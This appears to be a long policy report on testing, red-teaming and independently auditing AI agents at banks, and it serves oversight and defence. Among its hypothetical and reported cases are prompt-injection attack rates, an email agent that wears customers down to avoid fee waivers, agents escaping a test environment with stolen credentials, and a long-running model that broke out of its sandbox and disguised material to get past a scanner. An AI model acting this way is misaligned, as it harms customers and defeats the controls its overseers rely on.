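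Suppose the bank tells its email agent to keep fee waivers to a minimum. The agent finds that most customers give up if it asks them to send a signed form by post, so it starts asking everyone for one. It uses only its permitted tools, and no data leaks. An intrusion test could find nothing wrong while thousands of customers pay fees the bank should waive under its own policy.

Threat-led penetration testing would be especially likely to miss an agent that treats honest customers badly. The testers try to reach "flags", which are objectives in the firm's computer systems, such as access to a particular database. At most one scenario may go beyond threats that the intelligence provider has identified, and even that one should be based on a possible future threat.

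Supporters of the operational-risk view can reply that their field has always covered more than intruders. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Its categories of loss include fraud, system failures, improper practices towards clients and mistakes in processing transactions. The email agent's demand for forms would fit the category for client practices. Placing it in an existing category is consistent with the OCC's decision not to make AI a separate risk category.

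Banks can also test for this kind of harm through mystery shopping, in which testers pose as ordinary customers and check how staff treat them. Testers could send the email agent 100 requests for waivers that the bank's policy allows, varying the wording and the customer's fluency in English. If the agent refused 30 of them, or wore the testers down until they stopped asking, the bank would have found a serious fault without attacking the agent. *Control 2.20*, from an unofficial set of controls for financial firms, combines red-team exercises with tests on "golden datasets", cases with known correct answers.

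The reply is convincing about what operational risk covers, but classifying client harm as an operational risk does not ensure that anyone tests for it. Banks often track operational risk through records of past losses, and a new agent has none. If the agent wrongly refused fee waivers, the bank's fee income would rise at first. The loss might appear only when many customers complained or a regulator ordered compensation, perhaps years later. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework adds that AI's speed and opacity may make it harder to detect when a bank is breaking the rules.

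Security testers could overlook wrongly refused waivers just as they could overlook split refunds, so compliance and customer-service staff would have to write those test cases and judge the agent's replies.

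## The case for independent external audits

A bank's validators and security testers can examine the agent the bank built, but they usually know only what the developer publishes about the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders with deep, secure access should check whether developers' safety claims are true. They point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all face more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does.

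Advocates of external audits don't think it would be enough for developers to publish more. Some details would help attackers, and others mean little to anyone but a specialist. An auditor can study them in confidence and publish a conclusion. The developer's own testers also have access, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and managers may press them to narrow a test or sign off early. An auditor who works with several developers can also notice when one has skipped a test that the others run.

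Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, which found problems that developers fixed before release. But both institutes are government bodies, and the paper mainly proposes private auditors. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from wider auditing.

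The audits would cover the whole company, because an accurate audit of the flagship model alone can still be misleading. A developer may also run research models, versions customised for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a good result for the flagship model reveals little about them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Suppose a developer claims that it tests whether each model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and never releases one that fails. Auditors could check this claim at any of these levels.

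At AAL-1, limited assurance, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It uses several versions of the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and can switch some safety filters on and off. It also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. The team could plant hidden instructions and count how often the model followed them, but it would have to rely on the developer's statement that other models went through the same tests. The team's conclusion should state these limits. In the paper's example, auditors report that in three weeks of API access they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit.

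An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of release decisions and information about past incidents. They rerun some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could find that the developer had reported only its best results, or had overridden a failed test to meet a launch date. They could still miss a problem in records they didn't sample, or a training run the developer had hidden.

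High assurance, AAL-3, requires an engagement of several years. The auditors have full access to every model, can examine any decision, and review major releases as they happen. They also account for the computing power the developer uses, so that the developer can't easily conceal a large training run. If the developer changes something material, the certification lapses. Auditors at this level should catch most concealment, though a developer that compromised the monitoring equipment might still fool them.

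At AAL-4, the level for very high assurance, auditors assume that the developer may be trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams inspect hardware, make unannounced visits and rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues compare this to arms-control verification and think AAL-4 may one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss an evasion technique that nobody had thought of.

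The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers, for example those within three months of the state of the art. The paper does not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for any developer, because neither was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment started soon. Access has since deepened in at least one case, with Anthropic giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

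An AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, according to the paper's very uncertain estimates. A leading developer could easily afford this, but few banks would pay as much to have one agent checked.

### Grading independence

Assurance levels mostly reflect how much auditors see and for how long. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading the audit's independence. Their protocol covers audits of agents, including those in which the auditor also uses an AI agent. It grades three things from 0 to 3.

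| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, version, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the model's provider, who control the logs |
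| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | Different vendor, model family and tools | The provider, but only by inventing a record at the start, because later changes would show |
| 3 | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who had broken the secure hardware that produced the records |

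The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. It would be 0 if the auditor used the agent's own model and relied on the agent's account of what it did, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor.

The middle column matters because two systems built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and the auditor's AI tool each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1²). If the mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability is

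*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the 10% miss rate.

Ghanem and Al-Bander base their estimate of *ρ* on a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, so two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss about 5% of faults (0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09). The judges were scoring text, so the figure may not carry over to audits, but it suggests that using a different vendor's model helps less than one might expect.

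The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools, permissions and memory, works out who controls and pays each party, and compares the models and software on both sides. The auditor then grades every record that the conclusion depends on and probes the agent with attacks. Finally, a named person, never an AI system, signs the opinion, and the report includes all three grades. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

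Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with an agent that matches invoices to orders and delivery receipts. They consider four faults: a supplier's note with a hidden instruction to suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent. In their numerical model, an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs catches and reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed, and none of the other faults. An outside firm using another vendor's model, fixed matching rules and protected records catches between 77% and 90%, depending on the fault.

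Only part of that difference comes from the auditor being external. An internal team with protected records and a different model from the agent's catches at least 52% of each kind of fault. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches only 9% of most kinds, even with records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A bank choosing between the two might do better to buy its own auditors a different model.

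These percentages depend on assumptions, for example, that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm reports 90%. Reasonable changes to them move the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. The model also leaves out whatever human auditors would find themselves.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report no field trial on an agent. The only outside use they describe is by Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and graded its own records, which is self-review by the protocol's standards. The exercise still showed that an authentic record can be incomplete. Certisyn had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. Auditors must therefore now also state what each record covers.

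### Auditing a model and auditing an agent

Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that develop models, but not for those that only deploy other developers' models. They start with developers because one improvement to a model benefits every product built on it. In their view, an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, but deployers still need checks suited to their own industry and use.

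An audit of the card-dispute agent would cover much the same ground as the bank's own validation, but someone independent of the bank would do the work. None of it requires knowing how the developer trained the model. The developer's auditor, for their part, would probably never see a merchant's letter. The bank could use some of that auditor's findings, though:

| Finding about the developer | How far the bank could rely on it | What the bank would still have to check |
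|---|---|---|
| The company protects customers' data from theft | Largely, if the audit covered the service the bank uses | Its own logs and the agent's stored notes |
| It followed its release procedure | For the audited version | Whether it now uses a later version |
| The model obeyed 3% of hidden instructions in tests | For comparing models, and as a rough starting estimate | The rate with its own tools, instructions and letters |
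| The model can't reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Hardly at all, since refund fraud needs no such skill | What the agent's permissions allow |

Even the findings in the top two rows apply only if the bank uses the model in the form the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool, a looser filter or a change in request routing can alter the system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, the model might refuse to reveal an address in a chat but enter it in a form when a tool requires one.

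Banks already face this problem with other suppliers. Auditors' reports on outsourced services, known as SOC reports, often list controls that the customer must operate itself. A model audit could do the same, for instance by stating that its results assume a person approves any message containing customer data. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, while outsiders might get only a summary. Because a bank would need to see the controls it must operate, it should ask for that part of the report when it negotiates the contract.

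### Building a profession in the UK

The UK government has started by developing the AI assurance profession, without requiring companies to use its services. In its 2025 *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

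Certification could show that a tester is competent, but the tester might still lack independence. The UK's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people independent of the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the toolkit does not specify how independent they must be, so a well-qualified tester could meet the requirement while using the same model the agent runs on.

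### The US dispute over licences

Congress is debating whether the government should decide who may evaluate the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. The very largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

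Only the verification organisation would need a federal licence. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A Commerce Department official could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the organisation had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The organisation would have a defence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give it a strong reason to report problems in writing. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the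 House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Anthropic has been circulating a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

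Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and the leaked draft would not let the department set them. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

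Registration would be quicker to set up than licensing. But developers who can choose their evaluator have a reason to pick a lenient one, and licensing gives the government a way to remove lenient evaluators. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, adds that the FRONTIER Act would let licensed organisations compete to improve their methods because it would not write any one method into law.

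Both bills target developers, so neither would require a bank to audit its agents. A bank could still benefit from the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly compliance audit.

### Unsettled criteria

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and there is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model should be. The FRONTIER Act would have verification organisations judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but two competent organisations could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

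Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can begin by checking facts and by comparing a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry practice. This works well for a claim such as "we ran this test on the version we released" but badly for a vague one such as "our safeguards are robust". A developer that expects an audit may prefer to make vague claims, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures.

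The problem is smaller for a deployer's agent. An auditor can test the dispute agent's refund limit and its access to customers' records without a theory of how safe AI should be. Fair treatment of customers is harder to judge, but banks have complaint rules and past decisions that the auditor can compare with the agent's decisions.

### The shortage of auditors

Few people can examine both a frontier model and the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for their plan is to expand the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality. They suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract work to specialists in areas such as biology or computer security. The newsletter Policy Gradients argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market that attracts former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes.

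A market for audits would probably attract qualified people, but some could not start immediately. An engineer who has just left a developer may still own shares in it, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and auditing. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of auditors by starting the verification duty a year after the first licensed organisation has capacity to take on work, so the duty would never start if no organisation qualified.

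The shortage is much worse for deployers. Only a handful of developers would need a licensed verifier, but a single bank may have thousands of employees building agents. Outside auditors, like the bank's own validators, would have to focus on the shared platform and the most consequential agents.

### Clean reports and false confidence

A purchasing department that sees "independently audited" may stop asking questions. This danger is greatest at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels Brundage and colleagues currently recommend, because auditors at those levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception.

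They want every report to state its assurance level, scope and assumptions, and they want findings to expire when an assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, check new releases as they happen, and monitor settings continuously. Ghanem and Al-Bander want all three of their grades published because the overall grade hides too much. In their numerical model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch between 0% and 52% of the faults they are worst at catching.

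These measures help only if buyers read the details of an audit. A bank could make its staff do so by using its supplier form to ask for the version and settings the auditor examined, the assurance level and the expiry date, instead of whether anyone has audited the model. Staff could then reject an audit if the version or settings differ from those the bank is about to use.

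## The case for relying on existing duties

A US bank that launches an AI agent today can validate it, red-team it, pay an outside firm to audit it, or do none of these. Supporters of the current arrangement think the bank should keep that choice. They argue that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that an agent that drafts memos needs far less testing than one that pays refunds. They also say that compulsory validation is hardest on smaller firms, and that supervisors can already act against a bank that takes reckless risks.

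### Fixed rules and changing technology

The federal bank agencies left agents out of their April guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, goes further and concludes that traditional validation before launch is "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors keep updating and that employees use for problems the developers never anticipated.

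It also points to the risk of not using AI. Anthropic's Mythos model can find real software vulnerabilities, and criminals probably have similar tools. A bank is more exposed to attack while it waits for a defensive tool to pass a validation process designed for loan-loss models.

This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests, but a weaker one against requiring testing at all. The EU requires developers of the largest models to carry out adversarial testing but doesn't specify how, so the law doesn't go out of date when attackers find new methods. If nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour from its design, banks have more reason to attack it before launch.

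### What the banks asked for

Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. A week later, Campbell (2026, *Fed's Bowman*) reported that she thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, made a more detailed case in a letter to the White House science office in October 2025, when the 2011 guidance on model risk still applied. It argued that the lowest-risk models don't necessarily need independent review, and that examiners should look at a model's actual risk instead of checking whether the bank has reproduced every detail of a control framework. It complained that examiners can fault a bank's model governance even when no harm has occurred or is likely, while lenders without a bank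 charter usually face scrutiny only if they break the law.

The association also said that banks struggle to get test results and other information from AI vendors, especially when a community or mid-size bank deals with a very large vendor. That is plausible, though 83% of the association's members have more than $10 billion in assets, so it mostly represents larger banks.

In its letter, the association said it thought the 2011 text had "the right foundational building blocks" and wanted the agencies to clarify which AI systems counted as models and how much review each needed. It was not asking for agents to go without guidance, and it said uncertainty about these questions was itself delaying the use of AI. In April the agencies gave banks more flexibility over validation, as the association had asked, but left agents out of the guidance. Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote to the Treasury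 in June that a lack of regulatory clarity on agents was holding back innovation and putting banks and their customers at risk.

Two of the association's other requests would help with testing agents. It asked supervisors to use their existing power to examine vendors more often when those vendors withhold information, and to have vendors fix faults in widely used services. One examination of a developer could then replace hundreds of requests from banks with little bargaining power. It also asked all the federal agencies to let banks share examiners' confidential findings with technology suppliers, as the Federal Reserve already does. This would matter if an examiner found that a bank's agent obeyed instructions hidden in letters, because the developer might be the only company able to fix the model.

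The American Bankers Association told members of Congress that AI laws should set baseline standards without duplicating or contradicting banks' existing risk management obligations (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

### The tools examiners already have

Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, proposes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners use their existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He proposes this because federal guidance did not set rules. The reach of such tools depends largely on a rule from the OCC and the FDIC that took effect on 2 November.

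The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises bank supervisors' options. The mildest is a supervisory observation, a suggestion that the bank can ignore and doesn't have to show its board. A matter requiring attention (MRA) goes to the board, and the bank must correct the problem. Examiners can issue an MRA if the bank has broken a banking law. They can also issue one if the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and they could reasonably expect material harm to its finances or to the fund that insures deposits. If that harm is likely, or the bank has already suffered material harm, the agencies can find an unsafe or unsound practice, which can lead to a cease-and-desist order or a fine.

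The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### A bank that never tests and loses nothing

Suppose a bank has never red-teamed its card-dispute agent, which can refund up to $500 without approval. After a year the bank has lost nothing. An examiner asks what adversarial testing the bank has done, and the bank says it has done none.

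The examiner can recommend a red-team exercise in a supervisory observation. An MRA would be much harder to justify, because the examiner would have to show that running the agent untested departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC decline to list those standards, and they agree that a bank doesn't have to adopt best practices, even ones that examiners have seen at similar banks. The agencies reserve the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, but examiners will find it difficult to fault a bank for not red-teaming its agents if few banks do. Without a duty to red-team, the practice may never become common enough to count as a standard.

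The examiner would also need a reasonable expectation of material harm. The closest comparison is in the agencies' discussion of cybersecurity, where they write that unsupported operating systems and poor patching may be hard to offset with controls elsewhere, and that attackers commonly exploit them. An untested agent that can release million-dollar corporate payments might be a similar weakness. The refund agent probably isn't, as long as the payment system enforces the agent's limit.

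The agencies do not specify the period over which harm must be likely, which matters a great deal for agents. If an agent handles a thousand cases a day and fails once in every 50,000, any single case is unlikely to fail, but about seven will fail each year. An examiner could fairly call that failure likely, but would still have to explain how sending seven customer files to the wrong merchants would materially damage the bank's finances.

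If banking law required red-teaming, the missing test would be a violation, and the examiner could issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) without predicting any harm. The agencies reserve MRAs for substantive violations, but they can require a bank to remedy lesser ones.

### A bank that never tests and loses money

Suppose a ring of customers and colluding merchants wins 2,500 false claims of $480 each, and the bank recovers nothing. The bank loses $1.2 million, which is 0.06% of annual profit for a bank that earns $2 billion and 10% for one that earns $12 million.

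The OCC and FDIC say that an actual loss meets their standard only if it is material. The smaller bank could therefore face formal action over an attack that had no supervisory consequences for the larger one. The agencies partly correct for this by lowering the threshold for banks whose size, complexity or activities make them riskier, and by letting examiners assess the damage to a single business line, such as cards. They do not set a figure, so the larger bank's examiner would have to judge whether the loss was material.

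Even after a material loss, the agencies also require imprudence, because they don't want to punish banks for sensible risks that turn out badly. The examiner would again have to ask whether a prudent bank would have tested the agent, this time with a successful attack as evidence.

It would be simpler if the agent had broken the law. If it had violated the rules on unauthorised payments by wrongly rejecting customers' claims, the examiner could issue an MRA however small the loss, and customers might also sue.

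The agencies decided not to apply the new definition to individual managers. They reasoned that under it, someone whose misconduct barely affected a large bank's finances could escape penalty, then move to a smaller bank and repeat it. The older standards still apply to individuals, and some courts have read them to cover imprudent conduct whose possible consequences include "abnormal risk or loss". The manager who launched the refund agent without testing it could therefore, in principle, face action even if the bank did not.

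The table compares the three kinds of pressure a bank might face. The first two rows are hypothetical because no US banking rule or guidance yet calls for a red-team test of agents.

| | Never tests, no loss | Never tests, then loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule that requires a red-team test | The missing test is a violation, and examiners can make the bank correct it | The violation stands whatever the size of the loss |
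| Guidance that recommends a test | Ignoring it brings no criticism in itself | Examiners might cite it as evidence of what a prudent bank does, but would still need to show material harm |
| An examiner's question | The bank has to answer, and may receive a suggestion it can ignore | The earlier answer shows that the bank knew it had not tested, but formal action still requires imprudence and material harm, or a breach of law |

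### What the critics say

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate the AI industry. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands, including federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents, with findings made public, and no override of state laws. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) quotes their warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". Their main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They say reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for reaching goals, encourages reckless behaviour.

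*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this request with the federal bank agencies' decision to exclude agents from their guidance. But the attorneys general are mainly concerned with AI developers, and none of their demands would require a bank to test its refund agent. Their letter is still relevant to banks because OpenAI failed to contain its agents despite knowing far more about how to do so than most banks do.

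Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, disputes the idea that examiners can step in when they need to. In February, she and four other senators asked the OCC and FDIC to withdraw the rule, which was then a proposal (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC*, 2026). They argued that examiners would have to ignore unlikely catastrophes and wait until harm was evident, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*. In a June letter on the committee's website (2026), Warren added that deep cuts to the examiner workforce were leaving banks more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks. By late October, she had called on federal regulators to scrap their new limits on criticising banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

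The OCC and FDIC reply that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than an unsafe practice does, and that a "reasonably foreseeable" outcome doesn't have to be the most likely one. They think the new standard would have allowed examiners to act on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022, the year before it failed. Even if so, examiners can estimate interest-rate losses from a bank's balance sheet. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an attacker could fool a particular refund agent, and red-teaming is one of the few ways to get them. Examiners therefore have less evidence against a bank that never tests its agent.

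Examiners may also lack the expertise. The Consumer Bankers Association says the federal agencies have an AI knowledge gap and wants more training. It fears that poorly informed examiners will be too cautious, but they could also overlook a dangerous agent. Still, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

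Other critics told the OCC and FDIC that the rule neglects risks to consumers. One example is the email agent that avoids fee waivers by wearing customers down. The rule defines harm as damage to the bank's finances, so unless the agent broke a law, an examiner could do little more than make a suggestion.

Some practitioners worry that banks will treat the agencies' silence as permission. The opinion piece on regulatory silence supports flexible supervision, but it rejects most commentators' view that regulators were stepping back when they excluded agents, saying "the footnote is not a reprieve." The American Banker piece that predicted examiners' questions supports dropping a framework that didn't fit, but warns against putting nothing in its place. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21%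 had a mature way of governing them. The figures are not specific to banks, and "mature" is vague, but they suggest that many companies will deploy agents before they are ready to control them.

### A narrower duty

Most objections to a testing duty are to a broad one. Congress or the bank agencies could limit the duty to agents that can move money or send out customers' data without human approval. The rule could require an adversarial test before launch and after each material change, and let the bank choose the method. An agent that only drafts memos would be exempt. Smaller banks would still pay more relative to their size, though banks that use the same vendor's agent could share part of the cost.

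A harder problem is that a bank could comply with a cheap two-day exercise that finds nothing. An examiner who checked only that the exercise took place would be doing the kind of paperwork review that the Consumer Bankers Association complains about. The duty would need a standard for the testers' skill and independence, and the agencies would need examiners who could recognise a weak test. Even a weak test would leave a record of what the testers tried, which an examiner could question. For an agent that can pay out money by itself, that record is probably worth the cost of the test.

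## Can tests predict how an agent behaves over long tasks?

The bank has to decide how far to trust a clean test result, no matter who tested the agent. Validators, security testers and outside auditors can watch the agent through a few hundred runs, or perhaps a few thousand. It may then handle a million real cases, some of them longer and stranger than any in the tests.

### What a clean result rules out

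Suppose validators run the card-dispute agent on 300 past cases and it never issues a wrongful refund. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but a rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 wrongful refunds in a million cases. After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

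Rare failures are much harder to rule out. An agent that sends a customer's file to the wrong merchant once in 50,000 cases would pass a 300-run test 99.4% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 50,000 takes about 150,000 runs without a failure.

This calculation holds only if the runs are independent and the test cases resemble the real ones. Testers often violate the first condition by running ten scenarios 30 times each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 300 runs amount to ten observations, and the upper limit is 26%. Repeated runs measure the agent's consistency, but testers need new scenarios to learn how it copes with variety.

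A developer's claim of zero failures also needs an upper limit based on the number of runs. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Zero failures in 100 runs would leave an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, and zero in 1,000 would leave 0.3%. The improvement is large at either sample size, but a bank that expects to run the model a million times would want to know how many runs the test included.

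### Small risks over many steps

If each step again has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the formula that gave the dispute agent a 3.9% risk of harm over 40 steps gives about 39% over 500 steps (1 − 0.999^500). To keep the failure rate for a 500-step task at 1%, the agent could fail at only about one step in 50,000.

Testing steps separately can make an agent look more reliable over long tasks than it is. A validator who checked 3,000 single steps and found no failures could put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1% per step, but at that rate 39% of long tasks could still go wrong. Three hundred runs of the whole task without a failure would support an upper limit of 1% per task.

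Steps in a long task are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often tasks fail. Suppose the dispute agent misreads its instructions at the start of one task in a thousand and then gets every step wrong. It still gets 0.1% of steps wrong on average, but only 0.1% of tasks fail. The formula also doesn't account for an agent noticing and correcting a mistake, which may happen.

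The opposite case, in which the risk of failure rises during a task, is more worrying. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps and doubles with each further hundred. About 96% of 500-step tasks would then fail. A tester who stopped after 100 steps would see failures in fewer than 10% of runs and, assuming the risk stayed constant, would forecast a 39% failure rate for the full task. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. OpenAI has found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Validators should run some tasks at full length and record the step at which each failure starts.

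### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clear example of long-horizon behaviour that tests missed. OpenAI had given some staff access to an internal model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

In one run, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It searched for an hour before it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results. A test lasting half an hour would have shown the model staying within its limits.

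In another run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the material so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI published no counts with these results, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit.

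### Attack rates and failure rates

Suppose a red team gets the bank's email agent to change a customer's phone number in 20% of attempts. The bank should expect a much lower rate across real emails, because hardly any of them contain an attack. If one email in 10,000 does, and real attackers succeed as often as the testers, the agent will make one such change per 50,000 emails. That rate could jump within days if criminals learned that the attack worked, and the bank can't predict from the test when that will happen.

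An attacker can also try more than once. In a month-long public contest that Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI safety, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Towards AI reports that attackers compromised nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts. The two results are compatible, because if each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

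Test results also depend on the tester's skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, covers a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model. Many of the others may have given up quickly, but a bank that hired one of them could have received a clean report on a weak agent. Attempts on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time, but at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

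The same weakness can look small or large depending on whether a report gives the success rate for one attempt or for many. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts for attacks that hide instructions in material Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL reads. That figure makes sense only as the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 17% chance of success.

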